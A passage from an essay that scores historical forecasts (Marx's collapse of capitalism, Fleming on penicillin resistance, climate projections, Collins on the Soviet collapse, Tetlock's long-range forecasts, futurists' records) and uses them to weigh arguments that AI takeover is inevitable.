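Karl Marx was the main target of Popper's attack on historical prophecy. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote of the bourgeoisie, the class that owns the factories and other means of production, that "its fall and the victory of the proletariat are equally inevitable". In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that capitalist production begets "with the inexorability of a law of Nature, its own negation". He set no general deadline, but the *Manifesto* predicted that a middle-class revolution in Germany would lead immediately to a workers' revolution. The German revolution of 1848 did not lead to one.

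The mechanism starts with competition, which forces each factory owner to cut costs or lose business to rivals. Owners therefore reinvest their profits in machinery. Machines replace workers, and the unemployed compete for the remaining jobs, which keeps wages down. Large firms absorb small ones until a few owners face a huge, poor and increasingly organised working class. Economic crises become more severe, and in the end the workers take over.

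Marx also thought that the rate of profit would tend to fall. He divided the value of what a firm produces into *c*, the cost of machinery and materials used up, *v*, the cost of wages, and *s*, the surplus that goes to the owner. He believed that only labour creates new value, so the surplus comes entirely from the workers. The rate of profit is then

*s* / (*c* + *v*)

Suppose the surplus *s* and the wage bill *v* are both 100. If the firm also spends 100 on machinery and materials, its rate of profit is 100/200, or 50%. If every owner buys more machines to get ahead of competitors, and this spending rises to 400 per firm, each firm's rate of profit falls to 100/500, or 20%.

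Marx had good reason to think that growth did little for workers. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 the pattern reversed, with output per worker rising by 90% and real wages by 123%. This reversal had already begun when Marx published *Capital*.

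Some of Marx's defenders say that he never predicted falling wages. *Capital* says that the worker's lot must get worse "be his payment high or low", which may mean only that workers fall further behind their employers. That reading is consistent with the wage figures, but it makes the rest of the forecast harder to believe, because people whose living standards have doubled have much less reason to risk their lives in a revolution.

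The revolutions mostly happened outside the advanced industrial countries where Marx had expected them. Communists took power in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949, both mostly peasant countries, although Marx did suggest late in life that a Russian revolution might set off one in the West. In Germany and Hungary, communist risings after the First World War failed within months. The Great Depression came close to the crisis he had described, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed in 1933, yet capitalism survived it in every major industrial country.

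The step from misery to revolution failed because workers found other ways to improve their position. They formed unions, won the vote and used it. Governments limited working hours and later paid for pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Some did so partly because they feared socialism, so the forecast of revolution helped to prevent one. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative chancellor of Germany, introduced insurance for sickness, accidents and old age in the 1880s, hoping to draw workers away from the socialist party.

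The argument about profits has a separate weakness. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same, a new technique that cuts costs for the firm adopting it cannot lower the general rate of profit. Marxist economists still dispute his assumptions. If he is right, the rate of profit can fall as firms adopt such techniques only if workers' real wages rise, which would undermine the other half of the forecast. Marx listed several influences that could slow the fall in profits, such as cheaper machinery and foreign trade, but gave no way to calculate whether they would be strong enough to prevent it.

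Much of his analysis was right. Capitalism spread across the world, large firms came to dominate many industries, and severe crises kept returning. He gave no date for the collapse, so it could still happen. But a century and a half later, the industrial countries where he expected it first are still capitalist.

### Resistance to penicillin

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), the Scottish bacteriologist Alexander Fleming described how he discovered the drug by accident when a mould contaminated one of his bacterial cultures. Near the end he warned, "There may be a danger, though, in underdosage."

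Fleming illustrated it with an imaginary Mr X, who has a sore throat, buys some penicillin and takes too little of it. The dose doesn't kill the streptococci but makes them resistant. He infects his wife with the resistant bacteria and she gets pneumonia, but her treatment fails and she dies. The moral, Fleming said, was "If you use penicillin, use enough." He gave no date or probability and used the word "may", but he had evidence. Bacteriologists could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too weak to kill them, and the same thing had occasionally happened in patients.

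Bacteria become resistant through natural selection, though Fleming spoke of "educating" them. An infection can contain billions of bacteria, and a few may happen to carry a gene that protects them. Some staphylococci, for instance, make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. The drug kills the others, and the protected ones multiply in their place and pass to the next patient. This can happen again with every course of treatment.

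The prediction of resistance came true "before long", according to ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics*, and hospital records show how quickly. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, found that 14% of staphylococcal strains from patients there were resistant in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. *Global Burden of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance in 2019* (Murray and colleagues, 2022) estimates that resistance to antibiotics of all kinds directly caused about 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019.

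Fleming got some of the details wrong. He feared a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, but Britain restricted it to prescriptions in 1947, and resistance still spread in hospitals, where doctors chose the dose. Nobel Prize (2025) teaching material attributes resistance to overuse of antibiotics, whereas in Fleming's example the cause was too small a dose. Mr X's sore throat was also a poor choice, because doctors have still not found a clearly penicillin-resistant strain of the streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats, though the bacterium that most often causes pneumonia did become resistant in many places.

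These mistakes did little damage to the forecast because resistance could arise in so many ways. Restricting sales at chemists' shops still left thousands of hospitals where antibiotic use could select for resistant bacteria. New drugs helped patients enormously, but they also selected for resistance. Around 1960, doctors began using methicillin, which the staphylococcal enzyme cannot easily destroy, and British researchers reported staphylococci resistant to it in 1961. People could have slowed resistance by using antibiotics more sparingly, but each patient and doctor had a strong reason to use them immediately, while the harm fell mostly on strangers later.

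Fleming's forecast was also modest. He said that resistant bacteria would appear and kill some patients. He didn't say that antibiotics would stop working altogether, and most haven't.

### Greenhouse warming

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the warm ground sends back towards space. Adding more of it strengthens this greenhouse effect and warms the planet until it again loses as much energy as it receives. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He thought people would take thousands of years to add that much.

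In 1979 a group of American scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the existing computer models of the climate for the National Academy of Sciences. They found "no reason to believe" that the climate changes would be negligible if carbon dioxide kept increasing. Their best estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so a simple formula gives the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone:

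warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *C*₀ is the original concentration, *C* is the new one and *S* is the warming from one doubling. Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it now holds about 425. With Charney's middle value of 3°C for *S*, that gives about 1.8°C of eventual warming. The actual temperature also depends on other gases, on pollution that reflects sunlight and on the oceans, which warm slowly. The world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, and 2024 was about 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

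The most thorough check of the old projections is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues. It compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007 and drawn from 14 models, with the temperatures measured after each was published, so no model got credit for matching temperatures its makers already knew. The projected rate of warming was consistent with the measured rate in 10 of the 17.

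That comparison mixes errors in predicting greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on economics and politics, with errors in the physics of how strongly the climate reacts to them. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the Earth's energy balance. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. In a well-known 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues, the physics was much more accurate than the emissions forecast. The middle scenario projected warming about 50% faster than observed, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons because they destroy the ozone layer, and emissions fell sharply.

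This is the kind of success that Popper allowed for. The scientists had a conditional law, which they could test in the laboratory and against the past climate, and the condition kept being met. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so it accumulates, and slowing emissions does not remove what is already there. Solar panels, wind turbines and climate treaties have reduced future warming, but they have not yet stopped it.

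The projections were also much narrower than the fears they inspired. Palladium points out that activists and journalists turned estimates of a few degrees into claims that the Earth would become uninhabitable, and that several alarming predictions about flooded coastal cities have not come true on schedule. The essay understates the harm that a few degrees could do, but it is right to separate the projections from the fears. The forecast that held was about temperature, and its success doesn't show that every prediction about the effects of warming was correct.

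### The decline of the Soviet Union

Around 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins wrote *The Future Decline of the Russian Empire*, an essay he published in 1986 as a chapter of *Weberian Sociological Theory*. Tsirel (2017) recounts in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* that Collins predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in the next 30 to 50 years. He presented this forecast to an American public that, if anything, expected to lose the Cold War.

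Collins's general theory of the rise and fall of states begins, according to a summary by the blogger Ian Welsh, with two advantages that help a state expand. One is resources, including those of its allies, so the wealth of Western Europe and Japan counted on the American side. The other is a position at the edge of the map, where a state has enemies in fewer directions. Rome began on the edge of the Greek world, and Russia on the edge of Europe.

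A state that uses these advantages to expand can lose the second, its position at the edge. Tsirel explains that this had happened to the Soviet Union by 1980, when it had to guard against NATO in the west, China in the east and a war in Afghanistan in the south, and could no longer protect such a long border. Hall, in *On collapse of USSR*, also mentions Collins's "no intervening heartland" rule, which says roughly that a state cannot securely hold territory on the far side of another major power's core. An overextended state has to spend more and more on defence, and a defeat or a shortage of money can then break its hold on its provinces. Western estimates in the 1980s put Soviet military spending at 15% of national output or more, compared with about 6% in the United States.

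The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. The Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries in December 1991, about 11 years after Collins wrote his essay. He had given it at least 30. If he meant that the collapse would come between 2010 and 2030, his date was too late by roughly two decades or more. If he meant only that it would come within 50 years, he was right, but his forecast was much less precise. Either way he allowed too much time, which is unusual among people who predict the fall of empires.

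Other sociologists were unsure how much credit Collins deserved. Sanderson (1995), in the mailing-list message *re: collapse*, confirmed that Collins had made the prediction in advance but suggested that it "may be a piece of luck", since his explanation might not be the right one. *Macrohistory: criticism of the sociology in the long run* objects more specifically that the economy's stagnation and the army's decay were visible before the obvious failures in foreign policy, so geopolitics can't have been the original cause. Collins could answer that the cost of the empire was one reason the economy stagnated. But central planning and the mid-1980s fall in the price of oil, the country's main export, would have caused serious trouble even with shorter borders. One successful prediction isn't enough to establish which of these causes mattered most.

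The leaders' choices decided when the Soviet Union collapsed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, tried to rescue the system by allowing open criticism and competitive elections, and in 1989 he declined to send troops to save the governments of Eastern Europe. These reforms were a response to the decline, but they sped it up by letting nationalists and other opponents organise. A more brutal leader might have held the country together for many more years, and Collins's date might have looked fairly accurate.

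The economist Timur Kuran offered a deeper reason why nobody could have known the year. In a dictatorship people hide what they think, and each will protest only if enough others are already protesting. In one of his examples, a society has ten people. The first will protest alone, the second and third will each join if two others are protesting, the fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never join. The first person protests and nobody follows. Suppose the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other protester. The second then joins the first, which brings in the third, then the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. Beforehand, an observer would see almost no difference between the two societies. Someone like Collins may be able to tell that a state is growing weaker, but not which small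 event will start the collapse.

### The six compared

| Forecast | Stated confidence and horizon | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine (Ehrlich's version) | Certain, in the 1970s | Failed | Better crops and smaller families |
| Nuclear explosions | Certain within ten years, unless the powers restrained themselves | Failed | Safer weapons, cautious people and some luck |
| Collapse of capitalism | Inevitable, no general date | Has not happened | Rising wages, unions, votes and welfare |
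| Penicillin resistance | Possible, no date | Held within about three years | Selection in every treated patient |
| Greenhouse warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide | Held so far | Sound physics and continued emissions |
| Soviet collapse | Expected in 30 to 50 years | Held, in about 11 | A costly empire, a weak economy and reforms that loosened control |

All three failed forecasts described real pressures, and in each case people did more to relieve them than the forecaster had allowed for. People also tried to prevent the outcomes that came true, but new antibiotics and climate policy were not enough, and Gorbachev's reforms made things worse. Ehrlich, Snow and Marx, whose forecasts failed, wrote as if the matter were settled, while Fleming said "may", Charney's group gave a range and Collins allowed for decades of error. With only six cases, this difference could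 easily be a coincidence.

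## How much weight the record can bear

People can easily find historical cases to support almost any conclusion about alarming forecasts, from dismissing them (Ehrlich's famines) to taking them seriously (Fleming's resistant bacteria). A fairer test is to collect many forecasts by a fixed rule, ideally before anyone knows the results, and score them all. Very few researchers have done this for forecasts that look more than five years ahead.

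### Nuclear powers and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored one of these rare collections in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered the forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Sudan or Canada would break away, or whether the border between Russia and Ukraine would move. The researchers wanted questions that were difficult but not impossible to answer, so they left out countries like Iceland, which nobody expected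 to build a bomb.

Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, a base rate of 12%. India accounted for one of the five. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and accounted for two each. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%.

The researchers graded each forecast with a Brier score:

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

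The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always answers 0%, and the other always answers with the base rate for that period, which nobody could have known in advance. The experts were people who said they had worked professionally on the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Always 0% | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
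|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone did worse as the horizon lengthened, but even at 25 years both groups beat both rules. The nuclear experts did best, giving an average 25-year chance of 72% to the countries that later tested a bomb and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has comparably reliable principles for predicting when a country will break up.

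The forecasters erred in both directions. In their 25-year forecasts, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by about 3, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the border-change error is statistically significant. These results don't support correcting every alarming forecast downwards, as we could if people always exaggerated the chance of upheaval.

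These results do support some caution about confident forecasts. When non-experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for experts. On borders, both groups were wrong about a quarter of the time. Most of these forecasters did not claim to be nearly certain.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little reward for claiming certainty. Raising a forecast from 95% to 100% improves the score by 0.0025 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.0975 if it doesn't, so the change improves the expected score only when the true chance is above 97.5%. Ehrlich's famine forecasts, which he stated as certain, would have scored 1, four times as bad as a forecast of 50%. A stricter rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain and wrong.

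Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%, and 65% of the answers were 0%. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. They concede that sceptics could attribute the results to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

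Their most important caveat concerns catastrophes. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The nuclear experts' average was 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. No one used them, so the experts scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. History happened only once, so nobody can tell whether the yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or the risk was a billion times smaller. Forecasters who give a rare disaster low odds can therefore have an excellent record until it happens.

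### Two verdicts on the futurists

Predictions about technology are closer to the subject of AI, but the people who have scored them disagree about how good they were. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu found that well-known futurists had a dismal record. The same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked at predictions by three science fiction writers and called their record "fine".

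Luu started with Wikipedia's list of famous futurists. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues that technological progress keeps accelerating. One of Kurzweil's business partners had credited him with 86% accuracy and cited a list of his predictions. Luu checked the same list and counted 4 of 59 as correct, or 7%. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10%.

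Many of Kurzweil's mistakes came from extending a curve. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and would be growing by more than a year every year within ten years. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise didn't speed up.

Karnofsky argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and critics answered that nobody can see that far ahead. In response, he asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Asimov and Clarke got roughly half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. The predictions mostly looked 30 years or more ahead.

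Part of the gap comes from who was in each sample. Luu's futurists were known for bold claims about the future, while the novelists' predictions were often casual remarks, some of them about trends already under way. Luu also found people with better records, but he picked them from memory and admits this could bias the comparison.

The two projects also treated vague statements differently. Luu refused to score a claim that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove it wrong. Arb counted some such claims as correct, and gave credit for a passage that only asked whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy.

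Luu and Karnofsky also scored near misses differently. Luu counted them as misses, while Karnofsky left them out of his percentages. Suppose a writer makes 100 predictions, of which 30 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are nearly right. The writer's accuracy is 30% under Luu's rule and 50% under Karnofsky's.

Even a single prediction can be hard to grade. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, but Arb's scorer marked the prediction wrong, apparently because he took Heinlein to mean space travel for large numbers of people. In another case, volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Karnofsky relied on a tally of all their votes, 12% of which were for "true". Luu averaged the votes on each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105, or about 3%, were clearly true.

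Luu's strict rules are the better guide to an inevitability argument, because someone who says an outcome is certain is wrong even if the prediction is nearly right. Karnofsky's looser standard is reasonable for his question, which was whether thinking about the distant future is worth the trouble at all. But neither of them measured how confident the forecasters were, so their results don't show how often people are wrong when they say they are certain. Being right half the time is respectable for forecasters who gave even odds but terrible for those who claimed certainty.

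The economist Bryan Caplan's bets come a little closer. He reports that he has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who made extreme predictions. That is impressive, but he chose which bets to take and naturally picked the claims that looked weakest.

### What a list of false alarms can prove

People often use the record to dismiss worries about AI altogether. *Will AI Destroy the World?*, a newsletter article, argues that catastrophic predictions about new technologies exaggerate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. It cites the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who called the internet overhyped in 1995, the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that it would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's head, who gave the iPhone no chance of winning a significant share of the market. These are strange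 examples, because all three men underestimated a new technology. The article's other example, the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment, fits its argument much better.

Scott Alexander, whose essay on proving too much supplied the Bigfoot example, criticized this way of arguing in 2024. He was responding to a popular online thread that argued that because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, fears about AI would also turn out to be unfounded. He replied that people have also worried about things that then happened. He compared the thread's reasoning to saying that because someone once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, AI must be a fish.

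A list of past false alarms proves too much when it is used to dismiss a new warning. Someone could have used the same list in 1950 to dismiss the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and later to dismiss warnings about addictive painkillers, and would have been wrong both times.

Alexander tried to find a better version of the argument. The list might be meant as a reminder that alarms are usually false, but he replied that someone would then have to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, and nobody has counted either. Or each false alarm might be a small piece of evidence. It could be if someone had drawn it at random from all the alarms in history, but an example found by searching for false alarms shows only that at least one existed.

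Alexander also considered whether the coffee story might simply be a call for humility. He admitted that his own side argues this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, likes to point out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander concluded that such stories can refute only claims of complete certainty, which few people make.

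That is a fair defence of most people who worry about AI. But A. Nobody does claim certainty, and one sound counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

Some warnings also look false only because people heeded them and prevented the disaster. But someone who said the disaster was inevitable can't use this excuse, because they also predicted that prevention would fail.

### Early or wrong

Alexander's second reply concerns people who repeatedly give the same warning. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), he imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is fine each time. The patient, who by now thinks the doctor is a fraud, then takes 1,000 mg and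 dies.

The doctor never made a false prediction, because she said only that each new dose might be dangerous. *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf" problem because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. In Alexander's view, each more powerful system is like a larger dose. Its safe release is good evidence about systems of that strength, but much weaker evidence about far stronger ones.

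This defense applies to people who warn that something might happen, but not to anyone who says it will happen by a certain date. Ehrlich predicted disaster in the 1970s and Snow predicted it within ten years, and both were wrong.

It also leaves open how long someone can go on expecting an event that doesn't come. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen within the next 1,000 days, and you think each day is equally likely. After one quiet day you should still be almost exactly 99% sure, and after 500 you should be about 98% sure. Your confidence should fall sharply only near the end, to just under 50% after 990 quiet days. So a long run of apparent failures can be very weak evidence against a forecast, if the forecast allowed for them. But a forecaster who sets no deadline can stay 99% sure indefinitely, because there is no date by which the event must happen.

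Alexander's examples work partly because we already know how they end. People could have predicted every year for decades that Fidel Castro would die that year, and until 2016 they would have been wrong, but nobody would have concluded that he was immortal. We know that everybody dies, and that almost any drug is poisonous if you take enough of it. We don't have similar knowledge that increasingly powerful AI systems must eventually take control. An inevitability argument has to prove this, so the certainty of Castro's death is no reason to be confident in its conclusion.

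### Forecasts that nobody would survive to score

Every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed has been wrong. Anyone looking back would find this however dangerous the past had been, because a correct forecast would have left nobody to look back. This is an extreme form of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted.

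The point applies only to forecasts that everyone will die, because no one would be left to confirm them. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive to say that he was right. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would also have witnesses.

In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the more ambitious argument that disasters capable of wiping out humanity cast an "anthropic shadow" over the past. We can look back only from a world in which we survived, so our history will contain fewer of these disasters than their true frequency would suggest.

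Suppose there are 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape it, and 50 of the other 500 still have people afterwards. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, then have the catastrophe in their past. If the people on all these planets pooled their records, they would put the chance of a catastrophe at 9% when it was really 50%.

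The main objection is that our survival is itself evidence, which the argument leaves out. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued along these lines. Suppose we think the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. Of the 1,000 planets, 500 have people and a history free of the catastrophe if the chance is 50%, and 990 do if it is 1%. We are alive and have such a history, which is about twice as likely if the chance is 1%. So we should now consider 1% about twice as likely as 50%, just as we would if we had never heard of the anthropic shadow.

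Someone who believes in the shadow looks only at inhabited planets, and so overlooks that far more planets stay inhabited when the danger is low. Among inhabited planets, 500 out of 550 (91%) have a clean history if the danger is high, and 990 out of 991 (99.9%) do if it is low. Judged by those shares alone, a clean history is almost no evidence about the danger. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie illustrates the objection to this reasoning. If fifty trained marksmen fire at you and all of them miss, you couldn't have been there to notice any other result, but you should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

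The objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, though philosophers still disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. Humanity's survival so far may provide some evidence about the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, but it provides very little about what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has yet lived alongside one.

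### How far to discount certainty

The record does justify starting out less confident than a forecaster who claims certainty. Statisticians call this starting point a prior, the probability you give a claim before examining the particular evidence for it. Suppose half of the forecasts people once made with certainty, on structural grounds, came true. (Nobody has measured the real figure.) A new forecast of that kind should then start at 50%, however sure its author is.

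Evidence can still move a forecast's probability a long way from a starting point based on earlier forecasts. If the evidence is nine times as likely to turn up when the forecast is true as when it is false, it raises a starting probability of 50% to 90%. If only a tenth of the earlier forecasts came true, the starting probability is 10%, and the same evidence raises it to just 50%. The result also depends on the quality of the argument, which the record alone can't settle.

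Choosing the prior also requires judging which past cases are similar enough to count. Someone who groups AI takeover with religious prophecies of the end of the world will start close to zero, while someone who groups it with more capable species displacing weaker ones will start much higher. Both comparisons leave out important features of AI, and people tend to choose the one that fits what they already believe.

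People predict some things better than others, so it helps to judge the parts of a forecast separately. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short set of impressions from many old predictions, suggests that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible. They were often too optimistic about when, and showed little ability to predict the long-term effects on society. If that is right, the record gives us less reason to doubt that people can build superintelligent AI than to doubt claims about when they will build it or what will happen to humanity afterwards.

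The discount applies to optimists as well. Rutherford was sure that nobody would get useful power from atoms, and Snow was later just as sure that atomic bombs would go off. We should start by discounting the claim that AI will certainly never take control as much as the claim that it certainly will.

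## Five tests drawn from the record

The record of earlier forecasts gives an inevitability argument a starting probability, but it can't show whether that particular argument is good. To judge the argument itself, it helps to identify how failed forecasts differed from those that held up, and to turn each difference into a question about the argument.

| Test | Question | A case behind it |
|---|---|---|
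| Parallel case | Does the same reasoning lead to a known falsehood elsewhere? | The population of England and Wales more than tripled in the nineteenth century without mass famine |
| Rate | Has anyone measured the rate that drives the outcome, and will it stay high enough for long enough? | Population growth slowed, but carbon dioxide kept accumulating |
| Response | Does the argument count what people will do to resist? | Marx left out unions, votes and pensions |
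| Path | Do most routes, including ones nobody has thought of, end in the same place? | Bacteria became resistant even where doctors controlled the dose |
| Early sign | What should we see before the end, and have we seen it? | Resistant microbes appeared in laboratories first |

These tests come from six famous cases whose outcomes were already known, so sorting those six correctly is only weak evidence that the tests work. An author who fails a test hasn't ruled out some way the outcome could be avoided. That is enough to undermine a claim of certainty, but someone who claims only a serious risk, perhaps one chance in five, can fail several tests and still be right.

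### A seventh forecast

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Four countries then had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25 nuclear powers (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

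Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel had secretly built its first weapons by about 1967. India became the seventh in 1974, if we count a test explosion that it called peaceful. Today there are nine, including Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

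Kennedy said the spread might happen "unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks, but people who repeat his figures tend to omit that condition. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) replaces those words with an ellipsis. Without the condition, the forecast becomes an inevitability argument: states that can build the bomb will build it, more states can do so every year, and so dozens will soon have it. Many experts reasoned roughly this way. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of nuclear forecasts and found that the early ones were too pessimistic partly because they treated technology, rather than intent, as the driving factor.

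### The parallel-case test

Gaunilo's method also works on forecasts. An argument passes if an honest search finds no parallel argument with a false conclusion, or if its defender can point to a relevant difference between it and any such parallel. People usually misuse the method by picking one convenient parallel from many.

In 1963, Canada was an obvious test of the argument that every capable state would build the bomb. It had uranium, reactors and scientists who had worked on the wartime bomb project, yet it had gone almost 18 years without building a weapon of its own. A defender of the argument could have replied that Canada didn't need one because the United States protected it. That protection was relevant, but it applied equally to West Germany, Italy and Japan, which were among the countries people worried would build the bomb.

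Canada's restraint refutes the claim that every state able to build the bomb soon will, so the argument fails this test as a claim of certainty. Someone who wanted the opposite answer could have chosen tanks or military aircraft, which had spread to dozens of countries within a few decades, but Canada is the better parallel because it concerns the same weapon. Still, Canada's restraint was little evidence of what Sweden or India would do.

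### The rate test

Every inevitability argument depends on some process continuing fast enough to produce the predicted outcome. To pass the rate test, the argument must include a measurement of that process and a reason to expect it to continue over the whole horizon, as the climate scientists' argument did.

People often measure something close to the driving rate instead. In 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961, but according to Yusuf, it had four.

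Much of the disagreement about AI precedes any measurement. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and skeptics. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini argue that people reach these positions largely through their assumptions about time frame and trajectory.

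The time frame matters because people who look at different stretches of history find different trends. Ray Kurzweil draws a single curve of growing complexity from the Big Bang to the 2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and forecast much smaller effects. The economy may have little time to change in ten years, while almost any steady exponential growth becomes enormous if extended for long enough.

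Fisher and Severini describe three possible trajectories for progress, which depend on how quickly innovations appear relative to the bottlenecks that hold them up. If innovations appear faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks appear faster, it stagnates. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years over whether technological progress is exponential or follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

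The early part of the curve can't settle their argument. In the standard S-curve, a quantity *N* that is approaching a ceiling *K* has a growth rate of

*r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

where *r* is the rate it would have with no ceiling. When *N* is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the full rate, and even at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90%. Anyone measuring it at that stage would find what looks like exponential growth.

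Both sides have made bad predictions because of this. The historian Henry Adams extended the pattern of doubling coal output to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

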